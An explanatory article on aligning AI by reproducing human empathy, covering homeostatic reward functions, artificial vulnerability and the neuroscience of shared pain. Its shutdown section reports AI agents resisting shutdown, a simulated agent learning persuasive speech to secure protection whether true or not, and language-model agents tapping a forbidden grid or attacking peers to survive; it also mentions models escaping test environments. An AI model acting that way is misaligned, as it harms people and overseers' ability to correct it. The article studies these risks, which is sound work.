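# Aligning AI by reproducing the embodied basis of human empathy and social instincts

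## Human empathy and the proposal to copy it

Empathy is the capacity to share, understand and respond to the feelings of others. It is one reason humans often help others and refrain from harming them. Several researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) propose finding out what produces this behaviour in humans and building it, or something with the same function, into AI systems.

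Part of the proposal's appeal is that humans already provide a working example. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (2022) that nobody knows whether a very capable AI can be built and aimed at a chosen goal, and that nature has no example of this, whereas people who sometimes act altruistically are common. Doubt about the alternatives also plays a role. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton responded that he does not expect humans to keep control of smarter systems simply by outthinking them, as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*. If he is right, a great deal depends on those systems' goals.

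### Alignment and reward

This problem is usually called alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways of training such systems. A learner, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In the standard formulation, the agent looks for the policy (a rule that picks an action for every situation) with the highest expected value of $\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) uses this formulation for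 its simulated agents.

The reward function is the rule that assigns a numerical score to what happens to the agent, and so shapes the goals the agent develops. For chatbots, the basic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark outputs as good or bad, and training makes the good kind more frequent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likens this to operant conditioning of a mouse in a maze. The model then generalises from the marked outputs to some set of values, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) says the company hopes these match the values it intended.

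The goal an AI system learns may not match the one its designers intended. The reward may be a poor stand-in for what they wanted (goal misspecification), and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain reward. Or the system may learn a goal that fits all its training examples but carries over wrongly to new situations (goal misgeneralisation).

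Brains arguably have reward functions too. An essay in Asterisk explains that evolution could not reward only survival and reproduction, because an animal that learned only from those outcomes would learn too late. Evolution instead supplied many intermediate rewards, including ones for food, warmth, play and social bonding. On this view, copying human kindness means finding the rewards that concern other individuals and writing their equivalents into a machine.

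### Three kinds of empathy

Suppose someone sees a friend burn a hand on a hot pan. The onlooker may wince and pull back their own hand. This is affective empathy, which means feeling something like what one sees or believes another person is feeling. The onlooker may also work out that the friend is in pain and worried about tomorrow's piano exam. This is cognitive empathy, which can come with or without caring. The onlooker may also run the cold tap because they want the hand to heal for the friend's sake. This is empathic concern, or compassion, which means being moved by another's welfare for its own sake.

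Each of these components can occur without the others, though among friends in a kitchen they all happen within a second or two and are easy to mistake for a single reaction. The neuroscientist Jean Decety separates much the same components in *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025). A toddler may burst into tears at the scream with no idea of what has happened. An adult may feel the pain so keenly that he leaves the room. Psychologists call his state personal distress, and Decety observes that it can lead people to withdraw, or to help merely to feel better themselves. A thief may understand exactly how much the burn hurts and use the distraction to take the friend's wallet. A paramedic who has treated many burns may feel nothing in her own hand and still want the patient to recover.

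Concern is hard to separate completely from cognitive empathy, since nobody can be concerned about a person they believe is perfectly fine. But a concerned person can still badly misunderstand what is wrong. For example, a guest may wish a friend well but mistake the friend's silence for embarrassment and tactfully look away.

Measurements partly support dividing empathy into separate components. *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* (2025) found all four combinations of high and low affective and cognitive empathy in two large samples of the general population. In these samples, personal distress was associated with lower well-being, while empathic concern was not associated with anxiety or depression. These correlations show that people vary somewhat independently on these traits, but they provide little evidence about the underlying mechanisms.

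According to the review *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026), affective empathy relies on regions such as the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, while cognitive empathy relies on others, such as the right temporoparietal junction, and an intervention or illness can change one without changing the other. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) cites a study of brain-damaged patients that found a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impaired affective but not cognitive empathy and damage in another did the reverse. Concern also has a partly separate pattern of brain activity. In a brain-imaging experiment that Decety describes, participants listened to true stories of illness and homelessness and rated their own reactions moment by moment. Concern was associated with activity in the striatum and the ventromedial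 prefrontal cortex, and distress with activity in the insula and the somatosensory cortex. But the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also one of the two sites in the lesion study, so the kinds of empathy do not map neatly onto separate regions.

Researchers also disagree on the labels. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), a meta-analysis of empathy in manipulative and callous personalities, mentions a continuing dispute over whether the distinction between affective and cognitive empathy is meaningful and what belongs on each side. *Empathic disequilibrium in two different measures of empathy predicts autism traits* (2020) counts both concern and personal distress as emotional empathy, although they can lead a person to act in opposite ways. AI research uses the terms even more broadly. When Yoshida and Man give a simulated agent "affective empathy", they mean that a partner's internal state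 counts as part of the agent's own, and this definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

### From bodily need to helping

The proposals draw on a rough causal story about where human concern comes from. It has four links:

1. A body with needs gives an individual feelings. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, for instance, traces feelings to homeostasis, the process that keeps internal variables within the range in which an organism can go on living.
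2. Affective mirroring makes another's feelings register, because perceiving them activates part of the machinery for one's own.
3. Attachment decides whose feelings count, and how much.
4. Concern turns all this into action.

The onlooker in the kitchen has a hand that can burn, reacts to seeing another person's hand burn, is fond of that person, and goes to the tap to get water for the burn.

Animal experiments give the middle links some support. Rats will free a trapped cage mate, but Decety reports that a drug that blocks the spread of distress from one rat to the other stops them from doing so. Prairie voles groom stressed companions but not strangers. Decety thinks concern most likely evolved from parental care and later extended to other vulnerable individuals.

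The story doesn't describe every kind act, since the paramedic helps without wincing. Mirrored distress can also make people flee instead of help, and people who watch a competitor in pain may enjoy it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the same fast, involuntary registering of another person's feeling underlies envy and schadenfreude as well as sympathy. If so, an engineer who copied only the mirroring would be copying a mechanism that supports cruelty as readily as kindness.

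### What the proposals would copy

Four families of proposal take hold of this chain at different places.

- Artificial vulnerability starts with the body. The idea is to give a machine an internal state that it must maintain and can fail to maintain, and Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that agents in this position can come to care for others as well as for themselves.
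- Reverse-engineered social drives are Byrnes's programme: identify the innate human rewards behind compassion, leave out those behind spite, and put the edited set into an AI's reward function.
- Maternal instincts are Hinton's suggestion, which BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* (2026) quotes him as calling "the best I can do here, so far", and which he repeated in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).
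- Empathy learned from human text needs no designed drives, because language models pick up concepts of emotion from what people have written; a company press release, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI; They're Ready for Testing* (2026), cites an Anthropic paper of April 2026 in which such concepts influenced the behaviour of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, including its misbehaviour.

### An early version: mammalian values

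Before today's chatbots existed, Sarma and Hay (2016) proposed in *Mammalian Value Systems* to base the values of AI on emotional systems that humans share with other mammals. Their motivating example is a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. The robot does this because its designers failed to convey that the family loves the animal, not out of malice.

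Human values are too complex and contradictory to write down in full, so Sarma and Hay, like others at the time, wanted AI to infer them by watching what people do. One technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward function that would explain it. Any such inference needs a starting guess, and a better guess lets the AI learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

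To find that guess, Sarma and Hay split human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. They take their account of the mammalian part from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. The care system produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones and involves the hormone oxytocin. Panic/grief produces the pain of separation, which drives animals back to one another. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI with this mammalian core that studies all of digitised literature and film and gradually arrives at the subtler values of human societies.

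They also distinguish anthropomorphic bias, the mistake of assuming that any AI will behave like a person, from anthropomorphic design, which is deliberately building a particular AI with important features of the human mind. This distinction helps every later proposal, because the fact that AIs are not naturally human-like is no objection to anthropomorphic design.

The proposal is a framework, without an algorithm or an experiment, and it leaves unclear the role of the mammalian core, which is sometimes the AI's first guess about what humans value and sometimes the AI's own motivation. The difference matters because a good guess about human values is a form of cognitive empathy, which a manipulator could use. Only the motivational reading would give the AI anything like concern, but the core also includes rage and fear, and the proposal doesn't address whether to leave them out. Fear conflicts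 with another principle quoted in the proposal, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself. Artificial vulnerability creates the same conflict because it deliberately gives the machine a stake in its own survival.

### Body, function and reliability

Arguments about these proposals often run together three questions that need different evidence.

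Biology can at least partly answer whether concern in people and other animals needs a body, by looking at what happens to concern when pain, hormones or interoception (the sensing of one's own internal state) change. "Embodied grounding" here means the dependence of concern on having a body with needs of its own.

Even if human empathy depends on a body, a machine might be able to copy the body's function without having one. Hunger in a person needs a stomach, but a program can do some of what hunger does by acting to restore a number that falls over time. Christov-Moore and colleagues suspect that robust alignment might only emerge from something that experiences the conditions of embodiment. But they treat embodiment as a matter of degree, and count a simulated agent as partly embodied if it has to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. Empathic expression or processing in a system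 without a living body is called simulated empathy, a term that leaves open whether the system feels anything.

The empathy an AI expresses is weak evidence that its copy of human empathy would be reliable, especially when helping people conflicts with its other goals. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that an AI can give emotionally intelligent and useful replies whether or not it feels compassion. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) compares an AI that lacks such feelings to a psychopath, who wins a victim's trust with simulated empathy and then exploits it without regret. But the comparison assumes selfish aims as well as missing feelings, and whether an AI has comparable aims depends on its training.

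Real empathy does not guarantee good moral decisions either. In one experiment Decety describes, people offered the same amount towards a drug that would save one child as towards one that would save eight. Once they saw the single child's name, age and picture, they gave far more for that child. A faithful copy of human empathy would presumably have the same bias.

An AI built with human social drives would not be a faithful copy of a human. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes warns that human social instincts have always operated in combination with a human body, culture and pace of life, so the same drives may produce different behaviour in a machine. Designers therefore cannot predict an AI's conduct just by looking at people. They need to know how innate drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and Byrnes says that explaining this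 would take a textbook that nobody has written yet.

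## Bodily need as the source of value

The idea of artificial vulnerability comes largely from Antonio Damasio's account of feeling. Damasio holds that a feeling is an experience of the state of one's own body, through which an organism learns how well it is staying alive. For example, when the blood becomes too concentrated, sensors inside the body detect the change and the brain registers it in its map of the body. The mouth then automatically dries and the kidneys hold back water. The brain registers these changes too, and the person may experience the result as thirst. Damasio and Carvalho (2013) describe this sequence in *The nature of feelings* and think fear works in much the same way, except that it usually begins with something outside the body, such as a bear.

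The body also makes many corrections without any feeling, such as adjustments to heart rate that few people notice. According to Damasio and Carvalho, feelings mainly help an animal learn. Every body state is good or bad for staying alive, so a feeling has a value from the start. An animal that feels hunger attends to it, learns what brought it on and what ended it, and can act sooner next time. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, go further and argue that consciousness began with such feelings.

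Damasio's recent work ties feeling to living tissue. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, point out that the nerves that monitor the body's interior mostly lack myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates faster nerves. In mammals, about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut, lack myelin. Chemicals from the surrounding tissue can therefore alter these nerves' signals, which are slow and graded. Singer and Damasio contrast this with the fast, insulated circuits behind vision, language and reasoning, which they compare to deep learning networks.

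If feeling requires nerves and other body tissue to intermingle in this way, a program does not feel hungry just because it stores a number for its battery charge. Other theorists think the right information processing would be enough to produce feeling. In either case, the number could still serve some of the functions of hunger.

### A machine that can be damaged

Engineers often think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and people usually supply those goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed that an intelligent machine should also have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. A metal robot with a steady power supply is in little danger, so they suggested building machines from soft, damageable materials embedded with electronic sensors. In an example from Science News' *A will to survive might take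 AI to the next level*, the sensors detect a cut in the robot's skin that threatens its insides, and the robot starts a repair. A neural network would link such internal readings with sight and sound, which would let the robot learn what tends to come before damage. Man and Damasio expected the robot to invent its own ways of staying intact and to discover its basic values in the process.

They described this machine without building it. Three years later, Man, Damasio and Neven tested part of the idea in software in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their neural network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits change its learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts itself after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. Every hundred images or so, the program simulates the network on recent images with and without the change, and accepts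 the change only if it improves accuracy. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, the program will test a change in the wrong direction.

The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Exposing a learner to the consequences of its own mistakes can therefore help it adapt, at least on two simple sets of images. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that also adjust the learning rate, and the experiment included no other agent for the network to care about.

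The two have since taken the idea in several directions. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes both Man and Damasio, called for AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic, to avoid what they call sociopathic robots. Man has worked with Naoto Yoshida on simulated agents with linked needs. Damasio has received a US patent, according to Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*

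### Need as a number

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns bodily need into a reward function. Keramati and Gutkin devised it to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies (*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, 2014). They represent the body as a list of variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive.

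For a single variable $s$ with set point $s^*$, a simple version is

$$D = (s - s^*)^2, \qquad r = \beta\,(D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, use a set point of 0, $\beta = 100$, and food that adds 0.1 to an agent's energy. Suppose an agent's energy is at −0.4. Eating brings it to −0.3, the drive falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and the agent earns 100 × 0.07 = 7. The table gives the reward for the same food at other energy levels, ignoring the small amount of energy that the agent uses up at each step.

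| Energy before eating | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

The food is the same in every row, but its value depends on how much the agent needs it. A full agent even gets a negative reward for eating. Part of this difference comes from squaring the distance from the set point. If the drive were the plain distance, the food would earn 10 at both −0.4 and −0.1. Keramati and Gutkin use a curved drive because food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

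They also proved that maximising this reward amounts to keeping the body stable, provided that the agent discounts later rewards. In discrete steps, with discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = \beta D_0 - \beta(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t .$$

The agent cannot change $D_0$, its initial drive, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives small. Without discounting, a later recovery would cancel every loss, and the agent could nearly starve and then recover without lowering the total.

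Since drive is never negative, the equation also limits the total an agent can earn to $\beta D_0$, which is 16 for an agent that starts at −0.4.

### Needs and scores

An agent with this reward function is not necessarily vulnerable. A program could keep lowering a number called "energy" and reward the agent for raising it, without the number affecting how well the agent sees, moves or calculates. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a circular relation in which the state of the body affects the ability to look after it. An animal that goes too long without food becomes too weak to hunt. In one of their simulations, an agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can no longer move, so it cannot fetch the food that would restore its energy.

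Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest many ways to build this into a simulated agent. Its motors could weaken as energy runs low, for instance, or its memories could disappear at random. The simulation could also limit how much the agent computes at each step, or corrupt its model of the world.

Real computers have similar problems. Batteries run down, memory chips fail and processors slow down when they overheat. A warehouse robot with a weak battery may be unable to reach its charger, which is a clear case of circular vulnerability. A language model in a data centre is a much less clear case, because its operator supplies the power, other machines can take over from a faulty one, and the same model can exist in many copies. A hardware fault may interrupt a conversation without threatening the model. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio grants that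 someone can unplug a robot or take an axe to it, but he considers this a different kind of vulnerability from that of a body that grows, declines and dies.

Even in an agent with circular vulnerability, the variable may be something a programmer wrote, which raises the question of whether it is a need or only a score. Man and colleagues criticise earlier "homeostatic" systems in which designers told a program to keep arbitrary numbers within a range, although the program's operation did not depend on them. One rough test of whether a variable is a need is to delete the rule that rewards the agent for attending to it. A warehouse robot that gets no reward for charging will still stop when its battery is empty. But if an energy variable appears only in the reward function, running out of energy has no effect on the agent once the rule is deleted.

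The digit experiment falls somewhere in between. A network with a bad learning rate learns badly, so the variable matters to how the network works. But accuracy is the goal only because the programmers chose it, and they also supplied the labels used to measure it. Animals did not choose their set points either, but natural selection tended to remove animals whose set points failed to keep them alive, whereas a programmer can pick any number.

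Damasio's idea, as Crable describes it, seems closer to a score. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health", which undesired actions would upset and good actions would stabilise. Unlike a cut to a soft robot, which does damage whatever anyone thinks of cuts, a lie would damage this AI only if a programmer had arranged for lies to count as damage. The programmer would still have to specify which actions are bad, a problem alignment researchers already have with ordinary reward functions.

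### Why self-care does not produce care for others

The formula gives an agent no reason to care about anyone else. For example, the hungry agent, with its energy at −0.4, might be next to a second agent at −0.9. If the first agent eats the only piece of food, it earns 7. If it hands the food over, it earns nothing, because the second agent's energy is not part of its drive. It would still earn nothing if it knew exactly how hungry the second agent was. Yoshida and Man's agents did not learn to share when they regulated only their own energy.

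Man and Damasio thought robots would need more than a vulnerable body. Science News reports that they proposed two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy, with an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and those of others. A vulnerable body gives the agent a state of its own to which another's state can be linked, but designers would have to add the link.

Christov-Moore and colleagues try to derive care from vulnerability. They start with an agent that tries to keep its future options open, measured as empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens later. Over a long enough period, other agents can add to those options or take them away, so the agent can benefit from keeping them healthy and capable. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the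 world, so it may come to treat reliable, well-coordinated partners as part of itself.

The argument about options gives the agent a reason to help others as long as they are useful. A robot looking after a man with advanced dementia would gain few options by keeping him comfortable, and he might be too unpredictable for the robot to treat as part of itself. An AI much more capable than people might not need them. The idea of an expanding self would give a deeper reason for care, but the simulations that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite don't show a self expanding without help from its designers. In one, an agent whose representation included a pet's states gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move more freely. In another, agents cared for their partners only when the partner's need was part of their own drive.

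### Self-preservation and shutdown

A machine built to avoid damage may also have a reason to avoid shutdown. AI safety researchers worry about this even in machines without a built-in drive to avoid damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". On this argument, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, as a means to achieving it.

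*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in the argument. Agents can have several goals, and something that helps with one may not serve the whole set. For example, a robot might have the goals of fetching coffee and obeying its owner, who has just told it to switch off. But this objection is less reassuring about the machine Man and Damasio propose, because self-preservation is one of its goals from the beginning.

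The designers acknowledge the danger of optimising robots for self-preservation. Man and colleagues joke about what could possibly go wrong and suggest giving the robots empathy as well, but nobody has yet shown that this part of the design is reliable. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities, but they offer no test of either claim.

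The mathematics of set points gives a stronger reply. An agent that earns a point for every minute it stays on can always gain from another minute. A homeostatic agent at its set point has zero drive, so the most it can earn from then on is zero. If shutdown only ends the stream of rewards, the agent loses nothing by it. Starvation is different, because the agent loses reward at each step as its energy falls further below the set point.

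But this reassurance applies only to a satisfied agent. An agent at −0.4 can still gain up to 16 by staying on. Designers may also score shutdown differently. Christov-Moore and colleagues' agents maximise empowerment, which is zero in any state from which the agent can never act again. Permanent shutdown is therefore the worst possible outcome for these agents, even when their batteries are full.

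A satisfied agent may also act to prevent future needs. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Similarly, a robot with a full battery might learn to guard its charger against a person who had unplugged it before.

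Making shutdown the goal could also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and so stays on to keep taking them.

Designers could give a machine needs that only people can meet, so that it would suffer if people came to harm. This dependence gives the machine a reason to keep people alive and willing to help, but also a reason to manipulate them. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, used homeostatic reinforcement learning to build an agent with a lasting, damageable body and a partner who could protect it. The agent learned which ways of speaking made the partner more willing to protect it, and chose its words based on how the partner's response would affect its remaining life. Such an agent benefits from being persuasive, whether or not what it says is true.

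People and machines may also need the same resource. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of a language model in a simulated world where each lost one unit of power per turn and had to last 13 turns. The copies could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, and they were warned that tapping the grid would harm people in hospitals and homes. Even in the harshest condition, the battery held enough power to keep all four running if they shared it equally. Of the 11 models tested, some almost never used the grid, while others used it even when they had plenty of power. Scarcity substantially increased violations in nearly half of the models.

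Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, found similarly large differences between models. They placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food, without telling them to survive. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. In another test, they told agents to fetch treasure. When the route crossed lethal poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33% in three of the eight models, but three others complied every time. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition.

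These two experiments provide less evidence about artificial vulnerability than their titles suggest. In both, a language model died when its energy ran out, but low energy did not impair its reasoning before then. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to what the models learned in training. It also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with GPT-4o's attacks falling from 83% to 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. Both teams also used models from 2025 or earlier.

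Mohammadi and Yavari then gave their agents two more internal variables, guilt and satisfaction. Guilt rose when an agent tapped the grid, and satisfaction rose when it gave power to another agent. When either variable was high enough, the agent received a description of that state in words. This reduced violations by up to 54%, and some agents apologised and transferred power to others without being told to. Here too, the designers had decided in advance what the agents should feel guilty about. None of these experiments directly tested the shutdown objection. A direct test would require a person to try to switch off an agent trained on a homeostatic reward.

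## How another's pain registers in one's own body

A machine that regulates only its own needs has no link between another's state and its own. In people, affective mirroring provides part of that link. Most experiments on mirroring use pain, because researchers can cause it safely, vary its strength and dull it with drugs.

### From the sight of an injury to a response

When the onlooker in the kitchen sees a friend touch the hot pan, nothing happens to the onlooker's skin, so whatever they feel has to come from sight, sound and memory. *Oxytocin modulation of the insular cortex* (2026), a review, describes one hypothesis about how the brain produces this feeling. It centres on the insula, a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain, which receives signals from inside the body.

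1. Sensory and emotional areas process the scream, the grimace and the hand jerking back.
2. The insula translates these cues into the terms of the onlooker's own body. Its rear part represents the body's actual state, its middle part combines that state with what the onlooker perceives, and its front part (the anterior insula) generates a simulated body state. Oxytocin can adjust this processing.
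3. The anterior insula passes the simulated state on to the anterior cingulate cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the centres that control automatic functions such as heart rate.

The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain, and parts of it help prepare movements. In *The Sight of Others’ Pain Modulates Motor Processing in Human Cingulate Cortex*, Morrison, Peelen and Downing showed people short animations of dangerous objects, such as a sharp knife, and found that the sight of pain affected this preparation of movement. That may be why an onlooker pulls back their own hand when it is in no danger. The striatum helps motivate actions, and the amygdala helps mark events as emotionally important.

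The onlooker also has to keep track of who is in pain. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety asked volunteers to empathise with patients who felt no pain during surgical procedures but found a soft touch painful. When a soft touch hurt the patient, the volunteers' insula and cingulate cortex responded much as they did for patients with ordinary reactions. When a procedure would have hurt the volunteer but not the patient, other regions were also active, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps distinguish oneself from others. So people can respond to a kind of pain they have never had, once they have worked out that someone else feels it.

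Seeing someone else in pain can also make one's own pain worse. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (2019) describes an experiment in which people found heat on their skin more intense and more unpleasant while they watched an actor undergo painful heat. The effect was stronger in people who liked the actor.

### Felt and observed pain in the scanner

The best-known evidence for mirroring is Tania Singer and colleagues' *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). According to HealthDay's *Empathy not just an idea*, sixteen couples took part. The woman lay in a brain scanner while her partner sat next to it, and electrodes on both partners' right hands delivered painful or harmless stimulation.

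The anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active when a woman felt pain and when a signal indicated that her partner did. The areas that register touch and bodily sensation responded only to her own pain. Women who scored higher on empathy showed stronger responses in the insula and cingulate regions. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation itself.

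This became the standard view, but critics have since challenged it in two ways, summarised in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025). Some think the shared activity reflects arousal or unpleasantness in general. Others deny that the brain represents one's own pain and another's in the same way, since one region can serve different functions through different patterns of activity. The anterior insula and the cingulate cortex are among the regions most often active in brain-imaging studies of all kinds, as *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) points out, so they are certainly not specific to pain.

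Krishnan and colleagues looked for patterns of activity across the whole brain instead of single active regions. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people. They also showed the participants photographs of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to themselves. For felt pain, they used a pattern from earlier research. For observed pain, they trained a program to find a new pattern, which they tested each time on a person whose data had been left out of the training. The table shows how often each pattern correctly distinguished the strongest pain from the mildest, where guessing would score 50%.

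| Pattern | Felt pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| For felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| For observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differed reliably from guessing. The pattern for felt pain relied on the anterior insula, the cingulate cortex and areas for bodily sensation. The pattern for observed pain relied on the amygdala and on regions that people use to think about other minds, such as the temporoparietal junction. Even within the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex, which both kinds of pain activated, the two patterns did not match.

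These results count strongly against the idea that seeing someone in pain produces the same brain response as one's own pain, just less intense. They are weaker evidence that the two responses share nothing, because Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive one for finding shared patterns. The instruction to imagine the injuries may also have encouraged people to use the brain regions for thinking about minds, but a further group of 15 who only had to watch showed a similar separation between the two responses.

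### Dulling one's own pain

If people use their own pain system to respond to others' pain, a painkiller should reduce empathy. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* by giving participants a placebo, a pill with no active drug, that they believed was a strong painkiller. *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026) summarises the laboratory's results. The pill made electric shocks hurt participants less, and it lowered their ratings of how much the shocks hurt another person and how unpleasant it was to watch. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, reduced or abolished these effects.

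Alternatively, a person who has just found a shock mild may simply infer that it is mild for everyone. The participants knew that the other person had taken no painkiller, but people often judge others by their own experience.

Braunstein and colleagues tried to remove such beliefs by telling 35 people that both pills in the study improved the brain scans. Each person took naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain and empathy, since it blocks the body's natural pain relief. Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found another person's shocks less unpleasant to watch. Their estimates of the other person's pain did not change significantly.

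The two feelings did change in the same direction, but the result is awkward support for the theory because the prediction was wrong. The effects were also small, the drug did not change pain from cold water, and a technical fault made the brain scans unusable.

Results from other studies are also mixed. In *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* (2021), a placebo made another's pain less unpleasant to watch without changing how painful people judged it to be. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) found that dulling people's pain by hypnosis also weakened their brain's response to others' pain. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) found no sign that a placebo on one hand specifically reduced empathy for pain in the same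 hand of another person.

Dulling a person's own pain therefore probably makes another's pain somewhat easier to watch. It may also affect behaviour. Braunstein and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment from their laboratory in which a placebo painkiller reduced helping that required a personal sacrifice. They note that the original placebo studies all came from that laboratory and still need independent replication.

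### Cells that respond to both

A brain scanner averages the activity of millions of neurons, so it could miss a small group of cells that respond to both one's own pain and another's. Researchers call such cells mirror neurons. The name comes from studies of macaques, where some cells fired both when a monkey performed an action and when it saw another perform it. Some researchers trace shared feelings to the same mechanism, according to *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* (2024).

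*Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from this region in 17 rats. Each rat watched another rat receive shocks to its feet. The observer later felt a painfully hot laser on its own paws or tail, and heard a tone it had learned to associate with shocks. The researchers could follow 84 cells through all three conditions, and 59 of them responded to the other rat's shocks. Of those 59, 25 also responded to the laser but not the tone, 11 to the tone but not the laser, and three to both.

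The laser did not make rats squeak as the shocks did, so these cells were not just reacting to the sound of squeaking. Carrillo and colleagues also trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the firing of 69 cells. Without further training, it could estimate the strength of the laser on the observer's own body, with a correlation of 0.66 between the real and estimated values. A program trained on the laser could not estimate the other rat's shock unless the researchers restricted it to 11 cells that responded to both kinds of pain. This suggests that only some of the region's cells use a shared code for both. Those cells are mixed in with others, and a human brain arranged similarly could still produce the separate patterns that Krishnan and colleagues found.

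To test whether the region matters for behaviour, the team injected six rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and eight with salt water. The rats given muscimol froze much less while another rat received shocks, but as much as usual when they heard the frightening tone. Silencing the region had therefore weakened their reaction to another animal's distress without removing their ability to be afraid or hold still.

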